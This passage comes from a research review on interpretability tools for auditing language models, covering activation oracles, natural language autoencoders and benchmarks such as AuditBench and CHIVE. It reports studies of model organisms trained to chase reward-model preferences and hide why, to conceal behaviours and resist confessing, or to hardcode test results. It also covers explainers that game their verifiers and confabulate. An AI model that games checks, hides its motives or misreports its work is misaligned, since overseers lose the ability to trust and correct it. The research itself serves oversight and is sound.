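The difference may come from how much each test changes. Dingeto altered one claim at a time, but the second test replaced all the specifics at once. In one case it replaced "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment", which also changes the subject from maps to payments. The swapped quotations may also have included the final words of the text, which strongly affect the reconstruction. A wrong name can therefore be informative, just as naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still indicates the dynasty. A human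 reader could also infer the dynasty, so this isn't a private code, but a reader who believed the name would be mistaken.

### Descriptions that suit the simulator

Choi and colleagues scored their neuron explainer with a simulator instead of a reconstructor. In a public discussion of Steinhardt's proposal, a reader asked whether people had independently evaluated the explainer. The reader warned that, with enough training, such methods tend to produce explanations that sound good to a language model but not to humans.

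Steinhardt replied that the score compares predictions with real activations, so no language model was grading how good the descriptions sounded. But he conceded that there was some room for gaming, because an explainer can score better by writing descriptions that are easier for the simulator to use, and he wrote that this was "probably happening."

A false description is less likely to pass this verifier than to persuade a judge, because the verifier tests it against real activations. A description that has nothing to do with the neuron should predict its activations badly, however well it reads. But the verifier can't rule out descriptions that work for the simulator and make no sense to a person. Steinhardt addressed that problem directly with spot checks, in which higher-scoring descriptions looked better, but he gave no figures for them. The explainer also kept a small lead over the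 human expert when Choi and colleagues used an off-the-shelf simulator, so its advantage probably didn't come only from suiting one simulator. A test with human readers would be needed to show whether its descriptions are also better for people.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

One way to reduce filler is to shorten the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit them to under 500 tokens, so the verbalizer can't copy out a longer text in full. The Carthage results show that a limit can remove useless phrases. Another experiment, on Qwen3-8B, reduced the reward slightly for each token in the explanation. The mildest penalty made explanations 28% shorter without lowering the FVE, and a slightly stronger one made them about 40% shorter and lowered the FVE by 0.015. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for reconstruction, but the experiment didn't measure whether the remaining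 claims were more accurate. Under the harshest penalty, the verbalizer usually just repeated the last few words of the input, which is accurate but doesn't help an overseer.

The penalty for drifting from the warm start is meant to keep explanations in normal English. It can't make them true, because it pulls the verbalizer toward whatever Claude wrote, including any mistakes. It may also preserve filler that the verbalizer would otherwise drop. The garbled early runs are evidence that the warm start helps, but they don't show whether the penalty does. Writing quality declined during training even with both in place.

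Anthropic's advice to readers has more data to support it. Its researchers look for themes instead of relying on single claims, and the gap between 64% and 24% supports this, though about a third of thematic claims were still wrong. They also put more trust in claims that appear at several tokens. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared explanations for the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But explanations from one verbalizer aren't independent evidence, because if the warm start taught it a mistaken habit, the same mistake could recur at every token.

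A more direct test is to delete a claim and check whether the reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. The results were too noisy to judge individual claims, so they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". Deletion also can't expose a private code, because removing part of a code hurts the reconstruction too. Swapping in an independent reconstructor can expose one, but so far the evidence comes from Dingeto's toy systems.

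Another option is to reward accuracy during training, as *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* did by adding a bonus for the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the original text. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. A panel of ten language-model judges preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time. Ordinary training had more than doubled the FVE, but the same panel had preferred its results only 54.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The experiment shows that false details are not necessary for good reconstruction. But the bonus only requires an exact match, so a verbalizer could earn it by putting a real name in a false sentence. The bonus also doesn't check claims about the model's reasoning.

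Dingeto tried something similar with less success. To prevent false claims, the verbalizer was rewarded when changes to its claims affected the reconstruction. The reward went up, but an independent check of the claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had overfit to the verifier by learning to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that changed which units the reward counted.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task instead. An ordinary reconstructor makes a single guess, so the verbalizer earns no reward for narrowing down the possibilities unless that improves the guess. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west. Learning that it points north or south rules out two directions, but the average, and so the best single guess, is still zero. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and the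 verbalizer earns a reward for helping to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly northeast, "north or south" is enough to show that the answer is north.

This reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus-v1.5-8B, with similar gains in usefulness. Most claims still had no support in the text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward does not require such support. Bazzani and Mossing also report extensions that reduce the number of false claims.

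Dingeto proposes training the subject model so that a simple linear function can read chosen facts from its activations. In the template experiments, new autoencoders trained on these models almost always stated the chosen facts correctly. With Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, they were correct only 44% to 46% of the time, although the linear function could recover the facts reliably. The method also requires developers to retrain the model they want to oversee and to decide in advance which facts matter.

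Experiments on the subject model can provide stronger evidence for a particular claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the explanation, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between these activations to the model's real activation at the end of the line. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked cleanly only about half the time. The explanation was therefore right about the plan, even though it also included the invented line about a white jacket.

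A second experiment used a prompt in which the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made the model choose odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld think the model may only have responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized, because the added vector carries the meaning of the edit. On their reading, the experiment shows that the altered state affects the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain numbers.

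## Does a trained explainer read the activations or guess?

An explanation can also be true for the wrong reason. Suppose an overseer asks the explainer what a subject model is uncertain about while working on a math problem, and the explainer correctly answers "modular arithmetic". It may have detected the uncertainty in the model's activations. But if the model has just written a sentence about modular arithmetic, the explainer may only have recovered that sentence from the activations, which researchers call text inversion, and repeated its topic. It may also have guessed, since it is a language model too and has learned which steps in such problems cause trouble. The question may also have helped, because it implies that the model is uncertain.

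Text inversion adds little for an overseer who already has the transcript. Guessing is more dangerous because an explainer that relies on its own knowledge will be wrong when the subject model has different knowledge or goals, and an overseer most needs to know about those cases.

### Could a model answer from the text alone?

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the training data for LatentQA comes from a commercial language model, which writes a prompt that gives the subject model some trait, along with a question and answer about that trait. The prompt might tell the subject model to talk like a pirate. The explainer then learns to answer the question from the subject model's activations. Since the answers describe the prompt, an explainer could do well in training just by recovering the prompt's text.

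In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) checked whether the method's test scores depended on activations at all. In one test, the subject model reads a phrase about a country and the explainer has to name the country's currency. They put the same questions to an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that saw the text but no activations. Across six such tasks, this copy and the LatentQA explainer both averaged 0.64. With Ministral-8B, the text-only copy averaged 0.68 and the explainer 0.61.

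They also tested text inversion directly by training a separate model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations, then giving the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama. This method also averaged 0.64. The result shows that the activations contain enough of the text for the explainer to work this way, though it doesn't prove that it does.

A better test needs facts that the subject model has learned and the explainer hasn't. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people, gave each one attributes such as a home country and a favorite food, and trained the subject model on their biographies. The explainer got the country right 72% of the time when the facts fit stereotypes about the person's name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. It scored zero on every question when they invented the countries and foods too, although this version is very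 hard because the explainer would have to produce words absent from its training data.

Finally, the researchers taught the explainer facts about invented people that the subject model had never learned. An explainer that reported only the subject model's knowledge would have scored zero, but the trained explainer scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Lucky guesses may account for some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but any answers the explainer had learned could only have come from its own training.

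### How activation oracles work

Karvonen and colleagues released activation oracles in December 2025. They are LatentQA explainers with broader training. An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question in English. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation h at each placeholder becomes

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the subject model's activation and the bars stand for length. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 200) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of the activation but not its size. LatentQA replaced h with v instead. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this after the second layer, the oracle's activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

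The training data consists of a million examples.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle learns to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which words come just before or after, in web pages and chats |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Questions about the subject model's instructions, from the LatentQA data |

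Most of the training therefore rewards recovering or continuing nearby text. As a precaution, Karvonen and colleagues never train the explainer to predict words that overlap with those the activations come from. They also supply only one activation in two thirds of the classification examples, because a longer run of activations would make text inversion easier.

The main tests of the oracles used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden trait. In one test, versions of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed hidden instructions that arrived in code. The oracle recovered them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method, but prompting the model to reveal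 its instructions worked better than either. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind in three of four tests.

These results are good evidence that the oracles read something from the activations. The secret word was nowhere in the text, and the oracle had trained only on the original model, so it could not have learned the secret in advance. The oracles also did better than earlier explainers on a new version of the invented-people test. Oracles for open models named about 14% of the facts, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 named 35%.

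However, model organisms may be unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow topic shifts its activations even when it reads random text. When researchers added this shift to the model's activations, the model wrote text similar to its training data. Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using models that had also trained on ordinary chats, which made up 90% of the data for the secret-word models. Even so, a secret learned in normal training may leave a much fainter trace.

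### What happened with ordinary models

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles on Qwen3 models that nobody had trained to hide anything. A Claude Opus judge rated 49.4% of one set of answers about the models' reasoning as vague or generic. For example, "The model is uncertain about its calculations" is true of almost any math problem. More specific answers were often false. When the subject model was counting arrangements of plates, the oracle said the model was considering the letters in "BANANA". On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

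Jakkli and colleagues then designed three tasks in which nearby text shouldn't help. In the first, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the subject model wrote it. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The subject model may not have worked out the harder answers by then, but the oracle also failed on 1 + 1. The experiment didn't check whether the correct number was among the oracle's next most likely guesses.

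The second task was to detect sycophancy, which here means the subject model changing its answer to suit the user. Jakkli and colleagues found about 200 questions on which Qwen3-32B reliably switched from answer A to answer B when the prompt hinted that the user preferred B. The model's reasoning defended B without mentioning the user. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The oracle scored between 0.55 and 0.60. A simple classifier trained on the same activations scored 0.77, but this is probably too high because they tested it on its training data.

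In the third task, the subject model got either a complete problem or one with a key fact missing, such as finding a pool's area without its length and width. Jakkli and colleagues found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning in both cases. They ran the model on the incomplete problem and inserted the exact words it had written for the complete one. The oracle then received activations for the same tokens from both the complete and the incomplete problem.

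| Problem | Words at the point tested | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

The oracle gave the same verdict on the identical tokens in 53 of 54 cases, so the higher rate in the second row seems to come from the wording. The oracle identified what was missing in at most one of the 54 cases. The test assumes that activations at such bland phrases record the model's confusion, which may not be true. But that wouldn't explain why the oracle reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

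The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that the oracles performed at or near chance on all three tasks.

### Taking the activations away

Researchers can test how much an oracle relies on its own knowledge by asking it the same question without activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with topics that the Chinese government censors. Qwen has learned about the Tiananmen Square killings, for example, but often lies about them or refuses to discuss them. The oracle is a modified copy of Qwen, so it has the same knowledge.

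Across three topics, the oracle detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and in seven of nine without them. An ordinary Qwen that read the transcript managed five. Nine attempts are too few to show that activations made the oracle worse, but there is no sign that it needed them. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that the oracle's training weakened Qwen's habit of censoring itself. The conference version recommends this control for all future tests of oracles.

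The control can miss a subtler problem, which Anthropic raised when it announced activation oracles. A subject model might notice several things about a user without ever concluding that the user is Irish. The oracle could draw that conclusion itself and wrongly report it as the model's belief. It would still pass the control, because it needs the activations to reach that answer.

### Where the oracles do read something

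Jakkli and colleagues also found some tasks on which the oracles did well. In one, they steered a model toward pirate talk so weakly that its answer to a question about its day hardly changed. A language model that read the answer detected nothing odd, but the oracle described the steered model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". Neither text inversion nor general knowledge explains this result. The oracle's ability to detect weak steering may also help explain the results on model organisms, if narrow training changes a model in much the same way as steering does.

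The oracles also chose the reason for a change of course in the model's reasoning from four options, and were right 66% of the time. A language model that saw only the words at that point, such as "Wait", was right 47% of the time. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is three answers. The 47% is also well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the options must have given some of the answers away. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) controls for one such cue. It asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", then reverses the two words and averages the results, in case the oracle favors whichever comes last.

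The task was much harder without options to choose from. Jakkli and colleagues looked at 2,300 points where Qwen3-32B changed course and the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were specific and correct. The share fell to about 5% after they removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text.

They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model would change course for a different reason, but kept the same tokens at the point tested. The oracle gave the new reason in eight of them. Because the tokens were identical, the new information must have come through the activations. But in all eight, the answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. In one, the model had been checking the last digit of a product, and the oracle's answer mentioned uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit". So the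 oracle does read the activations, but often recovers only nearby text from them.

### How much did better training help?

*Building Better Activation Oracles*, published in June 2026, changed the training in four ways. The most useful change was to replace the LatentQA questions with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split the subject model's reasoning in two and asked about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on such questions rewards text inversion less. The other changes were to train on the subject model's own writing, supply activations from five neighboring layers, and double the strength at which they are added.

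The study also introduced AObench, a set of 11 tests that includes the arithmetic, sycophancy and missing-information tasks. The new training considerably improved results on one of the tests, which uses identical tokens from different contexts. The new questions raised the overall score, where 0 means chance, from 0.244 to 0.310, and all four changes together raised it to 0.435. A separate score for specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The oracles made more false claims at first, probably because their answers were more specific, but the later changes reduced these. The researchers call the gains in capability marginal and say the new oracles still hallucinate often. They designed the training and the benchmark around the same complaints, so the benchmark may make the changes look better than they are.

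They argue that some of the earlier failures came from how the tests scored the oracles. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" produced an AUC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUC, so this doesn't fully settle the matter. The two results could be compatible if Jakkli and colleagues calculated theirs from yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. The AUC of 0.83 might also partly reflect text inversion, since sycophantic reasoning supports a different answer from ordinary reasoning.

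The number of activations also matters. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with 50 when asked why a model was about to change course. With 50, it outscored an ordinary Qwen3-8B that read the full text. But more activations also make the text easier to recover, and a stronger model might get more out of the text than Qwen3-8B did. A stricter comparison would train a second model the same way but give it the text instead of activations. The researchers tried this once and got similar performance, but were too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence.

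Repeated sampling can filter out some wrong guesses. On a secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Of the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but fewer than one in five answers met that threshold. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the same kind of task and found that agreement across 20 samples worked best for free-text answers. But agreement doesn't show where an answer came from, because an oracle that always answers "10" to arithmetic problems also has perfect agreement across samples.

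*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle can fail to report a particular concept even though the activations contain it, so a missing report is also hard to interpret.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes text inversion an explicit step. One model rebuilds the text from an activation, and another answers questions from the rebuilt text. An overseer can catch invented details more easily by comparing the rebuilt text with the original. But the method is less suited to finding what the subject model never put into words.

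### Does a model explain itself best?

Most of these explainers are copies of the model they explain. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used three tasks to test whether this helps. Their privileged-access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them.

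The first task was to describe SAE features. The explainer received a feature's direction and learned to produce a published label for it. A simulator then scored its descriptions of new features, as in Choi and colleagues' neuron study. The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100. The researchers also tested the explainer on full activations and on differences between pairs of activations, neither of which appeared in training. The subject model was always Llama-3.1-8B.

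| Explainer | SAE features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five tries | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than a model almost nine times its size did. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score from a judge model, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

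But the advantage doesn't seem to depend on the explainer and its subject being the same model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, did equally well. The 70B model improved greatly once the researchers trained a step to convert the small model's activations into the 70B model's format, and on SAE features it caught up completely. On this task, "privileged access" may mostly mean that the explainer already uses an internal format similar to its subject's. Steinhardt's hope for small overseers would also require an explainer smaller than its subject, which the main experiments didn't test.

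In the second task, the researchers replaced part of the subject model's activations with activations from a different sentence, such as one about Rome instead of Paris. The explainer had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what. Qwen3-8B predicted 64.0% of its own results exactly, while Llama predicted 54.1% of Qwen's. When Llama was the subject, Llama predicted 48.6% of the results exactly and Qwen predicted 41.7%.

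This support for the hypothesis is weaker than it looks, because explainers trained without the inserted activation did nearly as well. Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own results and Llama 45.2%, so each model did better on itself without the activation than the other model did with it. Much of the advantage must come from what the explainer shares with its subject, such as the same factual knowledge and habits, and only about four points from reading the activation.

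The third task used no activations. The explainer saw a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and had to predict whether removing the hint would change the subject model's answer and, if so, to what. Qwen predicted 62.7% of its own results exactly. Llama predicted only 18.2% of its own, while Qwen predicted 33.1% of Llama's, so the hypothesis as stated failed for Llama. Li, Guo and colleagues note that each explainer still did better on itself than on the other model, and suggest that Llama was too weak at the task.

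Training was still necessary. Before it, Qwen reported an effect from the hint in only 0.4% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. An overseer can use a trained explainer's predictions even when they come from shared knowledge, as long as the explainer and the subject model continue to reason similarly. If further training gave the subject model new knowledge or goals, an explainer copied from the original model could lose this advantage and would then have to rely on what it could read from the activations.

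## What happened when trained tools were used in investigations?

Researchers have mostly tested trained explainers by giving them to hand-built agents as tools. Each of these tests compares an agent with the tool to the same agent without it, so it measures what the tool adds to an investigation. These tests can't show whether a trained explainer on its own would do better than a hand-built agent without one.

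### Finding a hidden motive

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a natural language autoencoder could help an agent discover a misaligned model's motive. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier exercise, in which Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate it without knowing its motive. Three of the teams identified the motive, according to *AuditBench*.

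The model's motive is to do whatever it believes a reward model would score highly. Reward models are the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 things that all reward models supposedly prefer, such as recipes with chocolate and answers that don't send users to a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why.

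The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the earlier exercise. It could always talk to the model it was investigating. Depending on the version of the test, it could also look up SAE features, read the autoencoder's explanations or search the training data. To win, the agent's report had to establish that the model knew its habits were documented flaws in reward models. Noticing a habit, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports.

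According to Anthropic, agents with the autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, ran the autoencoder over the response, and found explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases". SAE features showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

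The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, but it gave no benefit to agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, which tended to assume that the problem came from later training and searched there. The autoencoder mainly helped agents work out what the habits had in common, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

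These results are encouraging, but even the agents with the autoencoder failed more than five times out of six. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also knew which layer to train the autoencoder on, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases there. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. A change to the grading rules may also have improved the results. The researchers found that the old rules undervalued evidence from the model's internals, so they gave it more credit and checked the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

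It is also unclear how much of the autoencoder's output came from the activations. Its training text did not include the invented documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the autoencoder drew out the verbalizer's hidden knowledge of these documents. That would still be useful in an audit, but the information about the Oxford paper could have come from the verbalizer's own weights instead of an activation.

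### Tools that work alone but don't help an agent

A single misaligned model may be unusually easy or hard to investigate, so *AuditBench* uses 56 models. Each is a version of Llama-3.3-70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half learned the behavior from documents describing it and half from example conversations. All then learned not to confess, half by a weaker method and half by a stronger one that also penalized confessions.

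The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additional tools used a second language model to write a batch of varied inputs, ran the subject model on all of them, and gave the agent the results. These tools did not use the subject model's internals.

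| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Subject model continues varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Subject model writes the user's next message in varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Subject model completes answers with varied opening words | 51.6% |
| Steering the subject model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that used the subject model's internals included an activation oracle and an SAE, but no natural language autoencoder. How much they helped depended on how the subject model had been trained. For models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools reduced the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

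The activation oracle was one of the two best internal tools, and it made a large difference in some cases. For example, one model was skeptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the oracle. However, the agent succeeded in 15 runs when it could see a batch of completed answers, which required no access to activations.

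*AuditBench* also tested each tool without an investigating agent. In one test, a language model read a fixed set of the tool's outputs and guessed the hidden behavior. In another, a judge that was told the behavior checked whether individual outputs gave strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, a problem the paper calls the "tool-to-agent gap".

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the subject model continue raw text, it never did. Other tools distracted it. When the agent had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it questioned the subject model about a third as often and spent much of its effort on ideas from the summaries. It also sometimes failed to make use of good evidence. For a model that cheated on coding tasks by hardcoding the expected test results,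 the SAE found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

Some of this gap may come from the agent, which ran on the small Claude Haiku 4.5. In this test, the agent also couldn't ask the oracle its own questions, though that ability is the main attraction of an oracle. It received only the oracle's answers to one standard question about 50 fixed prompts.

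### Predicting the effect of an edit

The models in these tests had all learned their odd behavior on purpose. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked at behavior that nobody had planted. They built a hand-built agent system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds surprising behavior and tests what causes it. It has four steps:

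1. The subject model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behavior, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. An agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the subject model answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behavior occurs.
4. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

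In one case, a user's script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower" it appeared in about 57% of answers, and removing the rest of the script made no real difference. The agent concluded that Gemma was relying on the names instead of the arithmetic. An investigation like this costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models.

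Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a description of one edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the test included only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Guessing was difficult because the investigating agent had considered even the edits with little effect worth trying.

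Some predictors could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times per question. They could not edit the prompt or steer the model, since that would come close to running the experiment. The table gives each predictor's AUC (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) on 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With autoencoder | With SAE |
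|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the subject model either, even when it wrote out its reasoning. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the predictor's instructions.

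The predictors did take the tools into account. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", the default value in an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had leaned slightly toward the right answer.

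The tools helped in other cases, but the gains and losses roughly canceled out. With the autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail because their outputs describe the feature in the prompt and the behavior but almost never connect the two. They examined the autoencoder's output for 479 edits that had changed the subject model's behavior, and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed behavior and 30% of those that didn't. But these clues mostly repeated information the predictor already had from the transcript, and adding them to its estimates raised the AUC by only 0.001.

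This may be partly because an autoencoder's training doesn't specifically reward it for linking a word in the prompt to a choice the model makes hundreds of tokens later. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes. Or the information may be there, but current tools don't extract it. The best possible score is unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

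### Why the results differ

An autoencoder helped find a hidden motive but didn't help predict the effects of edits. The most likely reason is that a tool adds most when an agent can't get the information it needs from anything else it can read. In the search for the hidden motive, nothing in the conversations connected the chocolate recipes to reward models. In CHIVE, the cause is always something in the prompt, which the predictor has already seen.

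Karvonen and colleagues give a similar explanation. Because narrow training leaves such clear traces in a model's activations, an agent can succeed by looking for whatever seems out of place. With the secret-word models, for example, it can list the active concepts and cross out those that already appear in the conversation. Most natural behavior doesn't stand out this way. This would also explain why the autoencoder didn't help agents that could easily find the Oxford paper in the pretraining data.

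*AuditBench* fits this account only in part. As expected, internal tools were most useful with models trained on documents describing their own behavior. But the tools became a hindrance when models trained on the same documents were given stronger training against confessing.

The tests also required different skills. An agent looking for a hidden motive has to come up with the right idea, while a CHIVE predictor only has to judge an idea it is given. Supporters of autoencoders often recommend them as a source of ideas. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone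 had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the autoencoder was needed here. They described this case and three others from the same paper to two older Claude models, without revealing the causes, and asked for five possible explanations. Opus 4.5 named the cause of the Russian answers in its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.1 did so in all 10. For the other three cases, the models succeeded in at least 8 of 10 attempts. However, people who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions, and may have unintentionally included the most relevant details. An investigator also can't tell from a list of guesses which one to pursue first, but could from the autoencoder's explanations.

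Real audits also differ from CHIVE in other respects. In their announcement of the results, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of CHIVE's cases are fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Anthropic's audits examine more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more clearly. Auditors can concentrate on the cases where a tool's output is most surprising, and they often want to know what a model believed rather than what caused its behavior.

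A claim about what a model believed often implies a claim about what caused its behavior. If an auditor reports that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction, that is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims from these tools as no more than "suggestive evidence" and testing them by experiment where possible. They also point out that most published case studies don't show what an investigator could have learned from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

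### Using an agent's experiments as training data

CHIVE's experiments can also be used to train a model to predict its own behavior. Each experiment pairs a question (would this edit have changed what you did?) with a measured answer. The agent chooses which edits to try, but the answer comes from rerunning the subject model, so it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. A hand-built agent can therefore supply the large amounts of checkable data that Steinhardt's proposal requires.

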